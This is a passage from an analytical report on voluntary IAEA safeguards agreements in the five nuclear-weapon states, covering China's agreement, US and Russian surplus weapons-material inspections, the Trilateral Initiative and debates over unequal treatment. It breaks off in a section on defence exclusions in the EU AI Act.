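China joined the IAEA only in 1984 and was still outside the NPT. On 24 September 1985 its delegate, Zhou Ping, told the agency's annual conference in Vienna that China had decided to offer some of its civilian installations for safeguards "at an appropriate time". He did not say which ones. The Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection* reports that the announcement surprised the delegates.

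China and the IAEA signed an agreement on 20 September 1988, and it took effect on 18 September 1989. The IAEA published it as INFCIRC/369, in French as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989). Much of it matches the Soviet text almost word for word, including China's right to write and change the list, the IAEA's right to choose from it, and withdrawal by notification. The differences are these:

| | Soviet Union | China |
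|---|---|---|
| Plants mentioned in the preamble | Several power stations and research reactors | Some civilian plants, of no stated kind |
| Stated aim | More members for the NPT and wider, better safeguards | Peaceful use of nuclear energy worldwide, and the goals of the IAEA's statute |
| Inspection procedures | The same as at similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states | Those set out in the agreement |
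| Duration | While the Soviet Union belongs to the NPT, unless either side gives six months' notice | Indefinite, unless either side gives six months' notice |

The Chinese preamble relies on China's own declarations that it did not favour the spread of nuclear weapons, would require safeguards on its nuclear exports, and would use imported nuclear material and equipment only for peaceful purposes. It does not mention the NPT, which China had not joined.

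China joined the NPT in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state, so the treaty did not require it to admit inspectors. The treaty's rule on exports added little, because China had already promised in the preamble of 1988 to require safeguards on what it sold. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005), a report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists further commitments, which gave the IAEA more information about China's customers than about China. From July 1993 China volunteered to tell the IAEA about all its imports and exports of nuclear material, and in May 1996 it promised not to help any foreign plant that was not under safeguards.

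### Plants added at a supplier's request

Chinese companies mostly encounter safeguards when they import something. Two Beijing lawyers, Wang and Xu, in *Voluntary offer, formulation of terms under IAEA safeguards*, explain how a foreign supplier can get a plant onto China's list:

1. The supplier asks for safeguards, usually because its government has a nuclear cooperation agreement with China that calls for them.
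2. The Chinese importer obtains the consent of the plant that will use the goods and of the authority above it.
3. The State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence approves the request.
4. The China Atomic Energy Authority promises in writing to put the plant on the list.

The third step lets a defence-industry body keep a plant closed to inspectors, much as the Pentagon has a say over the American list.

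Wang and Xu add that suppliers seldom ask for any of this, because China is a nuclear-weapon state, and that the exceptions are the more sensitive items and technologies. Enrichment is among the most sensitive civilian technologies. *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the latest NPT report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, counts 30 facilities submitted for safeguards, including one uranium enrichment plant. The report does not explain why China submitted each facility, but the enrichment plant shows the kind of facility a supplier could get placed under safeguards by asking.

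Suppose a foreign company sells China the centrifuges for such a plant. The company's government worries that China might use them to make highly enriched uranium for weapons, or copy them for a military plant. Once the plant is on the list and the IAEA has selected it, inspectors can check how much uranium goes in and comes out, and how enriched it is. These checks address the worry about weapons uranium being made at the plant for as long as inspections continue, but they do little to prevent copying, because China could build the copies somewhere that is not on the list.

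The supplier's contract also makes it harder for China to take the plant off the list. INFCIRC/369 allows China to remove any plant as it sees fit, so removing this one would not breach its agreement with the IAEA. But it would break China's promise to the supplier, which could then refuse to sell it spare parts or anything else, whereas the NPT gives no government such leverage over China.

Suppliers of uranium are in a weaker position than suppliers of equipment. Under Article 22, when another agreement calls for safeguards on certain material in China, the IAEA can apply them either to that material or to an equivalent amount of the same composition. If China bought 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent, it could send the shipment to an unlisted plant and put 20 tonnes of its own 4 percent uranium under inspection instead. Each batch would contain 800 kg of uranium-235, or nearly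 11 significant quantities. The IAEA's accounts would balance, but its inspectors might never see the imported uranium. Suppliers can prevent this through their contracts, and Wang and Xu say that import contracts normally allow the goods to be used only in listed plants.

Some listed plants have also been technically useful to the IAEA. The 2026 report says that the agency selected China's demonstration high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a new commercial design, and worked out with China how to safeguard it. If China exports the design to countries with comprehensive agreements, inspectors will already know how to safeguard it.

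### The Chinese and Russian additional protocols

China signed an additional protocol in December 1998 and in March 2002 became the first nuclear-weapon state to bring one into force. According to its page on the *Agreement of 20 September 1988*, the IAEA published the text that April as an addendum to INFCIRC/369. Russia, which took over the Soviet agreement, brought its own protocol into force in 2007.

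Being first was easier for China because it did not have to accept the whole model text. The United States accepted all of it, with a national security exclusion, but China and Russia chose much shorter versions that mainly cover their nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states. A Chinese or Russian company that makes centrifuge parts for a domestic customer would therefore generally fall outside the protocol.

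The IAEA can still compare Chinese and Russian export reports with what the buyers declare, as it does with American ones. But neither protocol was designed to help inspectors look for undeclared plants in China or Russia.

### Why the two governments changed their minds

The Soviet Union said it was responding to pressure from non-nuclear countries, and there is good reason to believe it. Those countries had complained about unequal inspections since the 1960s, and by 1982 the Soviet Union was the only nuclear-weapon state in the NPT without an agreement. The timing also fits, since the Soviet delegation could arrive at the treaty's third review conference, in Geneva in September 1985, with inspections already under way. The memorandum that gave this motive was propaganda, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the circumstances support it here.

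Pressure explains less about China's 1985 offer, because China had no treaty partners to answer to at the time. China's 2005 report links the offer to the obligations it accepted when it joined the IAEA in 1984. But membership does not oblige a country to open its own plants to inspection, so the decision remains largely unexplained.

Both governments probably wanted the prestige as well. In 1990, Kokeyev and Androsov still described the Soviet agreement as a show of goodwill, in a study that was otherwise fairly frank about past Soviet policy. The prestige they gained depended on the audience. In the UN debate of November 1985, Indonesia and East Germany welcomed both offers. The American delegate praised China's announcement and did not mention the Soviet agreement, although only the Soviet agreement had led to inspections by then.

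Trade is the best explanation for what China did after 1985. The agreement's preamble contains China's promises about imports and exports, Article 22 provides for suppliers' conditions, and Wang and Xu describe companies using the arrangement for this purpose. There is less evidence about the reasons for the original decision. Western diplomats told the Los Angeles Times that China wanted to increase international confidence in the country while it planned an ambitious nuclear power programme. That is a sensible guess by outsiders, but Zhou gave no such reason.

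The Soviet Union had a different commercial interest, because it was selling reactors. Petrovsky said it had supplied seven power reactors to non-nuclear countries in five years and was building 22 more. A seller on that scale might well want its customers to see inspections as normal. This is conjecture, because the 1982 memorandum does not give exports as a reason for the offer.

There is even less evidence of a bargain between the nuclear powers. Neither agreement depends on what another nuclear power does. In its 1982 cable, the United States urged nuclear-weapon states in general to accept safeguards voluntarily, but it welcomed Gromyko's announcement after the fact and mentioned no deal. After inspectors visited the Soviet Union in August 1985, China may have disliked being the last of the five to hold out. Zhou spoke the following month, and that timing is the only sign that the Soviet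 decision led to China's.

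## Weapons material offered for inspection after the Cold War

None of the five agreements opened weapons material to inspectors. But by the early 1990s, the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads and had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than they needed. In 1993 the United States offered its surplus for inspection, and IAEA inspectors began checking some of it the next year. Starting in 1996, the two countries and the IAEA worked out how to inspect plutonium that still had the secret shape of a warhead part, but they never signed an agreement to carry out the inspections.

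### The American surplus

President Bill Clinton announced the offer on 27 September 1993. In a White House fact sheet from the same day, *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), the government promised to submit any fissile material "no longer needed for our deterrent" to IAEA inspection.

The United States offered surplus weapons material for inspection without a new treaty. It added stores of the material to its list under INFCIRC/288, and the IAEA selected them. McGoldrick, then a State Department official, explains in *US fissile material initiatives* that the Nuclear Weapons Council, a government body, decided what the armed forces could spare. Some of the surplus was in plants that still did weapons work, so staff had to separate it from the material the military was keeping.

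In September 1994 the United States listed about 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for inspection, and inspectors arrived the same month. It later added plutonium at Hanford, in Washington state, and Rocky Flats, in Colorado. McGoldrick wrote of "several tonnes" at Hanford alone, but later figures imply about 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities, at the two sites together. The Oak Ridge uranium amounted to at least 80 significant quantities, or about 360 if it was weapons-grade.

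According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the offer was meant to show that dismantlement was irreversible. INFCIRC/288 could not guarantee that because it included a right of withdrawal. The US government told the IAEA that it would not remove the Oak Ridge uranium for use in nuclear explosives, but this promise still allowed it to use the uranium as submarine fuel.

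Clinton declared about 200 tonnes surplus in March 1995. An Energy Department abstract from 1997, *Offering excess US fissile materials for IAEA safeguards*, divides the surplus as follows:

| Surplus plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Under IAEA safeguards at the three sites | About 12 |
| Uranium expected to become available within several years | 27.6 |
| Under study | About 85 |
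| In classified forms | More than 100 |

These amounts are only approximate, since they add up to more than 200 tonnes. Inspectors had reached only about 6 percent of the declared surplus. Close to half of the surplus was in classified forms, which ordinary inspections would have exposed. Much of the material from dismantled warheads was still in weapon components, and McGoldrick noted that the United States had no plant to convert them into less sensitive forms.

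### The plutonium at Savannah River

Puckett, Nicholas and colleagues report that the Energy Department was closing Rocky Flats and planned to start moving the site's surplus material in early 2000. The material went to K-Area, part of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The storage facility is in the building of a reactor that served the weapons programme for nearly 40 years before closing in 1992, according to the Savannah River Site's *K Area Complex*.

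In 2002 the United States and the IAEA began negotiating to put part of the store under INFCIRC/288. Hasty, Butler and colleagues (2020), in *How To Maintain Effective IAEA Safeguards While Reducing Facility Impact*, report that the IAEA first safeguarded one tonne of plutonium there and later another 1.8 tonnes. Those 2.8 tonnes equal 350 significant quantities. The whole store held about 11.5 tonnes of surplus plutonium in 2020, according to an Energy Department fact sheet obtained by the campaign group Savannah River Site Watch (2020). So about three-quarters of that plutonium was outside IAEA safeguards.

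At the yearly inventory, inspectors had about a dozen drums measured on each of two instruments. Between visits, the IAEA could remotely monitor more than 250 electronic seals on the stacks. In one year, the staff had to replace 73 of these seals because of faults or weak batteries. They often had to move several stacks of plutonium containers to reach a drum or seal, and some workers approached the site's annual radiation limit months before the year ended.

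Hasty and colleagues, who worked for the site's laboratory, proposed cutting the measurements to eight drums in 2020 and four a year after that. They calculated that by 2024 inspectors would still have 99 percent confidence of having found a problem that affected 3 percent of the drums. But four drums picked at random would reveal such a problem only about 11 percent of the time:

chance of finding at least one bad drum = 1 − 0.97⁴ = about 0.11

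The proposal therefore relies on adding together several years of measurements. That works only if the seals show that nobody has opened the other drums in the meantime.

The government has changed its plans for the plutonium. By 2020 K-Area was diluting some of its surplus for burial in New Mexico. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) announced advanced negotiations with companies that might use surplus plutonium as reactor fuel. Campaign groups quoted in nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) put the amount at 19.7 tonnes and demanded a public environmental review. IAEA inspections of any safeguarded plutonium that goes to a company will continue only if the company's plant is also listed and selected.

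### Inspecting a sealed container

Russia proposed a joint study of how the IAEA could inspect weapons material, and the Trilateral Initiative began in 1996. It aimed for a stricter arrangement than INFCIRC/288. Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that each country would choose what to submit but could not take it back. Inspections would be compulsory and would end only in certain cases, such as when the material had been consumed or diluted until nobody could use it.

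The IAEA considered adding a protocol to the existing voluntary agreements but decided against it, partly because it might have looked like another privilege for nuclear-weapon states. Ordinary safeguards were also hard to apply because they begin with a declaration of what each item contains, and for a warhead component that information is secret. The NPT bans helping others acquire the bomb, so neither country could let international inspectors learn how its weapons worked.

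The three parties found no instrument that could measure a component without collecting secret data, so they decided to use standard instruments and hide the readings. A machine would compare each measurement with a published threshold and show the inspector only whether the item had passed. The specialists called these tests "attributes" and the equipment that hid the data an "information barrier".

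Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list three attributes:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in American and Russian weapons.
- The mass of plutonium is above a threshold agreed for the site.

Each plutonium isotope gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a gamma detector can identify plutonium and estimate the ratio. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in small bursts. A neutron detector counts these bursts to estimate the mass of plutonium-240, and the gamma reading gives its share of the total. Suppose the container holds 231 g of plutonium-240, which makes up 6.6 percent of the plutonium:

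total plutonium = 231 g ÷ 0.066 = 3,500 g

If the threshold is 2 kg, the inspector sees the same green light for a container with 3.5 kg as for one with 2.1 kg, without learning either mass.

The barrier had to keep inspectors from learning the owner's secrets while assuring them that the owner had not rigged the lights. A box that always showed green would protect the secrets, but inspectors could not use it to verify the material.

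The designers put the detectors and computers inside shielded cabinets to protect the owner's secrets. The computers had no hard drives and kept the readings only in temporary memory. If anyone opened a cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate security circuit cut the power and erased the data.

To reassure inspectors, the machine also had an open mode, in which they could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. The security circuit did not communicate with the measuring equipment, so the equipment should work the same way in both modes. But inspectors could not test the machine on a warhead component whose contents they knew, and the unclassified samples might be very different from such a component. The barrier also made ordinary faults harder to diagnose. Two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic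 data.

Even a machine that reported every result correctly would not have given inspectors the figures for a normal material balance. If 100 containers each passed a 2 kg test, they held at least 200 kg in total but might have held 400. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea describes how inspectors planned to track the plutonium anyway. They would watch the perimeter of the plant that converted the components, let in only monitored containers of plutonium, and use normal methods to measure everything that came out. Once a year they would go inside to check that no components had accumulated there.

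The planners also accepted much larger losses than ordinary safeguards allow. They used 1 percent of the monitored stock as a working guide, reasoning that a smaller loss would not change the strategic balance. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. One percent of 34 tonnes is 340 kg, or more than 42 significant quantities, while inspectors in a country with no nuclear weapons worry about losing even one.

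### The machines that scientists built

American scientists showed the first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The next summer, in a separate project, they used a second one to measure a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. That machine tested six attributes, including whether the plutonium was metal, roughly symmetrical, and more than a few years old. These extra tests would make it harder to pass off an ordinary lump of plutonium as part of a bomb.

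Russian scientists built a machine with the original three attributes at Sarov, a closed nuclear city, and the United States paid for it. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, describe a three-day trial in June 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative had ended. These were the results for three of the plutonium samples:

| Sample | Plutonium present? | Ratio below 0.1? | More than 2 kg? |
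|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The Russians also tested a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium, and the machine gave the correct result. It shut down properly when they opened a door during a secure measurement and when they cut the power.

The American observers were not allowed into the room, so they followed the trial by telephone from another building and watched video of it each afternoon. To check that the recording was new, they gave the Russians unpredictable objects to hold up on camera, such as an airline baggage tag, and telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave.

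The trial showed that the machine could sort known samples correctly, but the Russians used no secret component. They simulated one by filling in a groove that marked the container as unclassified. The inspectors also had to rely on a machine that the other side had built and was operating, which is the hardest part of the problem. The American demonstration of 2000 did use a real component, this time with the Americans presenting it and the Russians inspecting.

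### Why no agreement followed

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to agreeing a model text, according to Shea. But George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament programme NPT members had adopted the year before, which included completing the initiative. Vladimir Putin's government was also less keen than its predecessor. The separate plutonium deal of 2000 had already drawn attention away from the talks.

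In September 2002 the two governments and the IAEA declared the working group's task "fulfilled". In their joint statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), they promised immediate expert talks on future cooperation and another high-level meeting a year later. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, found that no such trilateral meetings took place. He thinks calling the project a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon.

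The parties had still not agreed who would pay for inspections, which would cost $10 million a year by one unofficial estimate. They also disagreed about when plutonium was beyond recovery. In the parallel plutonium talks, Russian experts argued that mixing it with radioactive waste and turning it into glass would be too easy to undo, while the Americans thought the radiation was enough of a deterrent.

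The IAEA also had no settled way to make sure that its equipment gave true readings. Mayhew explains that if the agency supplied a machine, the host country might test it by secret methods, reject it without giving a reason, and refuse to return it. The parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but were still working out how when the project ended.

Shea and Mayhew both blame politics more than technology for the end of the talks. They are probably right, since $10 million a year was a trivial sum for the two governments. But they may be too optimistic about what more time would have achieved, given that Shea himself called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task in 2001.

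When the United States put the K-Area plutonium store at Savannah River under INFCIRC/288, it said it would change the terms once a trilateral agreement took effect. The talks failed, so the plutonium stayed under INFCIRC/288, the weaker agreement. No Russian weapons material came under IAEA inspection through the initiative.

### The plutonium left in the arsenals

The American inspections and the trilateral plans both started with material that its owner had declared surplus. Suppose a country says it has 100 tonnes of weapons plutonium and submits 40 for inspection. Inspectors can confirm the 40 tonnes and watch them for decades. If the country actually has 120 tonnes, its arsenal holds 80 instead of the 60 it admits to, but the inspection results would be the same.

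Such inspections also do not limit the size of an arsenal unless the country stops making new material. Clinton proposed a treaty to ban production in the same 1993 announcement, but governments have never concluded one. The United States and Russia did stop producing highly enriched uranium for weapons and agreed in 1994 to close their plutonium production reactors, so their surplus was a real reduction.

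The Trilateral Initiative is good evidence that military secrecy need not rule out all inspection, but weaker evidence that governments will accept inspection of weapons they still want. Its planners considered identifying particular models of warhead, and even starting the checks when crews removed warheads from missiles. But they chose to accept secret components without trying to prove that the components came from a warhead.

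## What the five agreements have in common and where they differ

All five voluntary offer agreements let a government take back what it has offered, whereas the inspections that the United States and Russia planned for their surplus plutonium would have been permanent. The agreements differ in how freely the government can choose which plants are eligible, what it must do to withdraw material, and why it made the offer. Under Euratom's rules for France, the European Commission's inspectors can visit every civilian plant, so there is no selection step.

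| Agreement | Who draws the civilian boundary | Who selects within it | How material or plants leave | Stated purpose | What inspectors may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The government, which may leave out only plants with direct national security significance | IAEA | By notice, with no reason required | To encourage NPT membership by showing that inspections bring no commercial disadvantage | Material in selected plants stayed in peaceful use or left as the agreement allows |
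| Britain | The government, which may leave out plants only for national security | IAEA | By advance notice, for national security | The same as the American one, in the 1976 text | Same |
| France | The government, as it chooses | IAEA | By notice, with no reason required | To encourage more states to accept safeguards | Same |
| Russia | The government, as it chooses | IAEA | By notice, with no reason required | More NPT members and better safeguards | Same |
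| China | The government, as it chooses | IAEA | By notice, with no reason required | Peaceful use of nuclear energy and the goals of the IAEA's statute | Same |
| Euratom, in France | Article 84 for specially processed defence material; France under the 2025 regulation | Nobody, since all civilian plants are open | France assigns it to defence | To check that holders use material as they declared | Civilian material went to its declared use |

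According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024), the United States lists all its civilian facilities as open to IAEA inspection. France listed 17 in 2024, and China now lists 30. But the IAEA selected only one American facility that year and three French ones, so the wider American offer has not led to more inspections.

### The ten facilities under inspection

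In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states. Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) gives the breakdown from the agency's annual report, along with figures for the three countries that have item-specific agreements:

| State | Facilities under IAEA safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 store | 1 |
| Russia | 1 store | 1 |
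| China | 1 power reactor, 1 enrichment plant | 2 |
| Britain | 1 enrichment plant, 2 stores | 3 |
| France | 1 fuel factory, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 enrichment plant | 3 |
| India | 11 power reactors, 3 fuel factories, 2 stores | 16 |
| Pakistan | 7 power reactors, 2 research reactors, 1 store | 10 |
| Israel | 1 research reactor | 1 |

The entries for the five nuclear-weapon states were the same in 2022. The IAEA checked more than 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide in 2024, so these ten made up less than 1 percent. The five states have more than half of the world's power reactors, but only one of those reactors, in China, was under IAEA safeguards, compared with eleven in India.

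Counting facilities understates the coverage, because some of the ten hold very large amounts of sensitive material. Britain has about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium, or 17,500 significant quantities, nearly all of it at Sellafield, where the IAEA has selected stores for inspection. Inspectors learn much more there about material that could be used in weapons than they would at a dozen ordinary power stations.

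The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in each of the five countries, but some figures are available from France and Britain. In 2024 its inspectors made ten visits to France and spent 61 person-days at the La Hague reprocessing plant, the Georges Besse enrichment plant and the Marcoule fuel factory. The French agreement would allow about 950 inspector-days a year at a single plant with one tonne of plutonium, and La Hague handles several times that amount of plutonium. Britain's regulator counted 37 IAEA inspections in its 2024 report.

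According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), the agency considers whether another agreement requires it to inspect a facility, whether inspectors could try out new methods there, and whether checking exports at source would save money. None of these factors concerns the chance that the host government will use the material in a weapon, which is where the IAEA starts in a country like Japan. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how staff identify the routes by which a country could get material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route of two years or less as "near term". Short routes, and routes that use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, get the most frequent and intensive checks.

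That calculation makes little sense for a country that already has warheads. The IAEA has nevertheless drawn up country-wide inspection plans for France and Britain. It has put off deciding how its newest planning method should apply to the five nuclear-weapon states until it has dealt with the states that have comprehensive agreements.

### "Or had been withdrawn"

In its yearly Safeguards Statement, the IAEA draws a conclusion that covers any hidden material as well as declared material only for countries with both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. For other countries with comprehensive agreements, the conclusion covers only declared material. Japan has received the broader conclusion for every year since 2003, according to its nuclear regulator, 原子力規制庁 (2026).

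For the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency checks only for "undeclared withdrawal" of nuclear material from the selected facilities, and its conclusion allows for material that "had been withdrawn" under the agreement. A government that gives notice of a withdrawal passes this check, whatever it does with the material afterwards.

The IAEA can draw a conclusion about the United States after inspecting a single store, yet for 2024 it drew none about Bhutan, which has hardly any nuclear material. The American conclusion covers only that store, while one about Bhutan would have to cover everything the country has declared. The agency lacked the information to support such a broad claim because Bhutan was one of 15 countries that still had an old simplified agreement for states with little or no nuclear material. That agreement suspends the country's duty to report its initial stock and most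 of the agency's rights to check it.

The IAEA's wording for India, Israel and Pakistan is stricter than its wording for the five states with voluntary offer agreements. It concludes that the items under safeguards in the three countries "remained in peaceful activities", without the phrase about withdrawal that it uses for the five. The IAEA needs that phrase because the voluntary offer agreements include a right to withdraw material. A weapons programme does not by itself explain the phrase, since India and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons.

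In the notes to its statement for 2023, the IAEA said that nobody had withdrawn material from the selected facilities in France, Russia or Britain. It said the same for 2022. By leaving out China and the United States, it implied that material had left a selected facility in at least one of them. The withdrawal may have been routine. For example, a shipment from a Chinese enrichment plant to an unlisted fuel factory would count as a withdrawal. But the IAEA did not publish the amount or the destination.

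Even the clear statement about Britain covers less than it seems to. The British government's own list for 2022 includes a small withdrawal of plutonium, presumably from a facility the IAEA had not selected.

### The charge of discrimination

Non-nuclear-weapon states still complain that the NPT's inspections are unfair, despite the offers that the five nuclear-weapon states have made since 1967. At meetings in 2023 and 2025 to prepare for the 2026 NPT review conference, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, called on the five to accept comprehensive safeguards.

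Taken literally, this demand would cover every civilian plant in the five states and stop their governments from moving civilian material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve countries that includes Japan and Australia, has made a more modest request. It wants the five to put more facilities under IAEA safeguards to reduce the difference in treatment.

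The NPT's 2010 review conference adopted something close to the milder request. It called for wider inspections of peaceful plants in the nuclear-weapon states, provided they were done as economically as possible and within the IAEA's resources. It deferred comprehensive safeguards in those states until the world had eliminated nuclear weapons. The next two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, adopted no final document, mostly because of disputes over disarmament and regional security.

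Part of the argument in 2026 was about additional duties for countries that already accept comprehensive safeguards. The European Union told the IAEA's board that a comprehensive agreement with an additional protocol is now the NPT's "current verification standard", and referred to a joint paper on this for that year's review conference (EEAS). Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations responded to such demands in a 2026 statement, insisting that signing an additional protocol must remain "entirely voluntary". Brazil, Argentina and Egypt still had no additional protocol in force at the end of 2023. An extra inspection duty for such countries widens the gap between them and the five nuclear-weapon states unless the five accept more as well.

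The argument has also spread to submarines. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the United States and Britain and is negotiating with the IAEA over how to safeguard their fuel. At the agency's 2025 conference, Egypt asked for "non-discrimination" in the arrangements, which could set a precedent for other navies. China has twice put the plan on the conference agenda and wants all member states to take part equally in the decision. Yet China doesn't have to agree any arrangement with the IAEA for its own nuclear submarines.

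### Would more inspections be worth the money?

Defenders of the present system argue that safeguards exist to catch countries secretly making nuclear weapons. The NPT does not forbid the five nuclear-weapon states from making them, so inspectors could count every fuel rod in the United States without finding a violation of that kind.

This argument is somewhat circular. More inspections would detect so little because the five states insisted on a right to withdraw material. If Britain gave up that right, moving plutonium from Sellafield to a weapons factory would be a violation, and inspectors would have a good chance of noticing it. The civilian stock is about 18 times as large as the military stock Britain declared in 1998, so keeping it out of weapons would be a real limit. Even with full civilian inspections, though, Britain could still make new plutonium in a military reactor.

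The defence also assumes that the only purpose of inspections is to detect secret bomb-making. The American and British agreements were written to spread a commercial burden more fairly, so that a Japanese company, for example, would have less reason to complain about unequal paperwork. Inspections can serve that purpose whether or not the inspected country has nuclear weapons.

Cost is a better argument against full coverage, and it already worried the negotiators in 1970. In 2023, the IAEA spent €161.8 million from its regular budget and €28.4 million from extra contributions on nuclear verification. It reported that its workload was growing faster than its funds.

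A rough calculation suggests what full coverage of the United States might cost now. In 1985 the American list had about 250 facilities:

average spending = €190.2 million ÷ 1,300 locations = about €146,000

250 American facilities × €146,000 = about €37 million a year

That would add about a fifth to the total, but it could add considerably more, because many of the 1,300 locations are small and a large fuel plant takes far more work to inspect than the average location. The expense would still be small for the United States, which could pay for the inspections itself. Inspectors are scarce partly because governments, including the five, have chosen not to pay for more.

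If the aim is to stop more countries from getting the bomb, the IAEA is right to send its next inspector to a country without nuclear weapons, where the inspector might find the first sign of a secret programme. In most American power stations, the same inspector would confirm that ordinary fuel was where the company said it was. The case for more inspections in the five nuclear-weapon states therefore has to rest mainly on fairness, unless those governments also give up the right to withdraw material from safeguards.

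### The commercial promise

One way for the United States and Britain to keep their promise of equal treatment was to put their companies through the same inspections as everyone else's. For a few years in the 1980s, the United States came fairly close to doing this with its fuel factories.

The American agreement no longer provides the commercial equality it promised. The one American facility selected in 2024 is presumably the plutonium store at Savannah River, which belongs to the government and has no commercial competitors. Urenco is the clearest example of the unequal treatment. It has British, Dutch and German owners and enriches uranium in those three countries and in New Mexico. The IAEA inspects its European plants, but the American plant was not among the selected facilities. Russia has the world's largest enrichment industry, and the IAEA had not selected any of its enrichment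 plants either, although the Russian agreement never promised commercial equality.

Companies in non-nuclear-weapon states have more administrative work. In 2025, Japanese holders of controlled nuclear material filed 4,958 accounting reports with their government, according to 原子力規制庁's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果及び国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026). Officials inspected 127 facilities and other sites, some of them alongside the IAEA. American companies also keep accounts for their own regulator, so not all of this work is extra, but few of them have to prepare for an international inspector.

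The agreements failed to equalise the burden of inspections, but the resulting disadvantage seems to have been much smaller than West Germany and Japan feared in 1967. Exxon found that inspections added very little to its costs, and Urenco has become one of the world's main enrichment companies with IAEA inspectors in its European plants. The offers were probably more useful in persuading countries to join the NPT than in protecting their companies afterwards.

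### Growth on paper, little growth in the field

The five states have agreed to open more to inspection since the 1980s. China had no agreement until 1988 and now lists 30 facilities. Britain says all its enrichment and reprocessing has taken place under safeguards since 1998. All five have additional protocols, and the United States was the first of them to host a visit under one. Britain and France accepted more limited visits, and the Chinese and Russian protocols do not provide for any.

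Inspections have not kept up with these promises. In late 1983 the IAEA had five American facilities under inspection, including two power reactors and a commercial fuel factory. In 2024 it had one, a storage facility. The Soviet Union offered power stations and research reactors, but the only facility under inspection in Russia is also a storage facility. When Britain left Euratom, the plants that the IAEA does not select lost outside inspections. Both Euratom and the IAEA still inspect in France, and in China the IAEA now inspects a power reactor and an enrichment plant. The IAEA had ten facilities under inspection across the five countries in each year from 2022 to 2024.

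## Defence exclusions in AI laws and agreements

Governments have already written defence exclusions into their rules for AI. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence and lets each government decide whether to cover national security. Two voluntary documents from late 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, use much looser wording.

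### "Exclusively" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply AI in Europe and for some of their customers. Article 2(3), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems "where and in so far as" they are sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion applies to private companies as well as armies.

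Suppose a company sells the same system to hospitals and to an army. Its purpose isn't exclusively military, so the company can't escape the Act by finding a military customer. But the army's own use stays outside. The Act's preamble covers several such cases in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*:

| Case | Result under the Act |
|---|---|
| A targeting system sold only to armed forces | Outside |
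| One system sold to both hospitals and an army | The seller must comply, but the army's use is outside |
| A civilian system that an army later adopts | The army's use is outside |
| A military system that the police later use for ordinary crime | Inside, and the police must make sure it complies |

The recital's wording is broader than the article's. In the copy that DATUREX reprints, the recital's last sentence excludes a civilian system from the Act when someone uses it for defence, and does not contain the word "exclusively". A company could argue that the Act stopped applying to its whole product on the day an army started using it. That argument would probably fail, because a recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it, and the words "in so far as" limit the exclusion to the military use.

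Because the exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, civilian regulators can still get information about models that armies also use. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The regulator can learn from a company's tests that a model is good at finding software flaws, but not which flaws an army has used it to find.

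The company could also train a copy of the model on classified data and sell the result only to a defence ministry. That version would be outside the Act. The regulator would know only what the model was like before the extra training, which might have changed it in important ways.

The Act treats general-purpose models and the systems built on them separately, and its defence exclusion mentions only systems. Read literally, the exclusion would cover a ministry's targeting software but not a frontier model that a company had trained solely to run that software. I doubt that any regulator would enforce this reading against a defence ministry, and the ministry would have a good argument under the clause protecting national security powers.

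### Who wanted the EU exclusion

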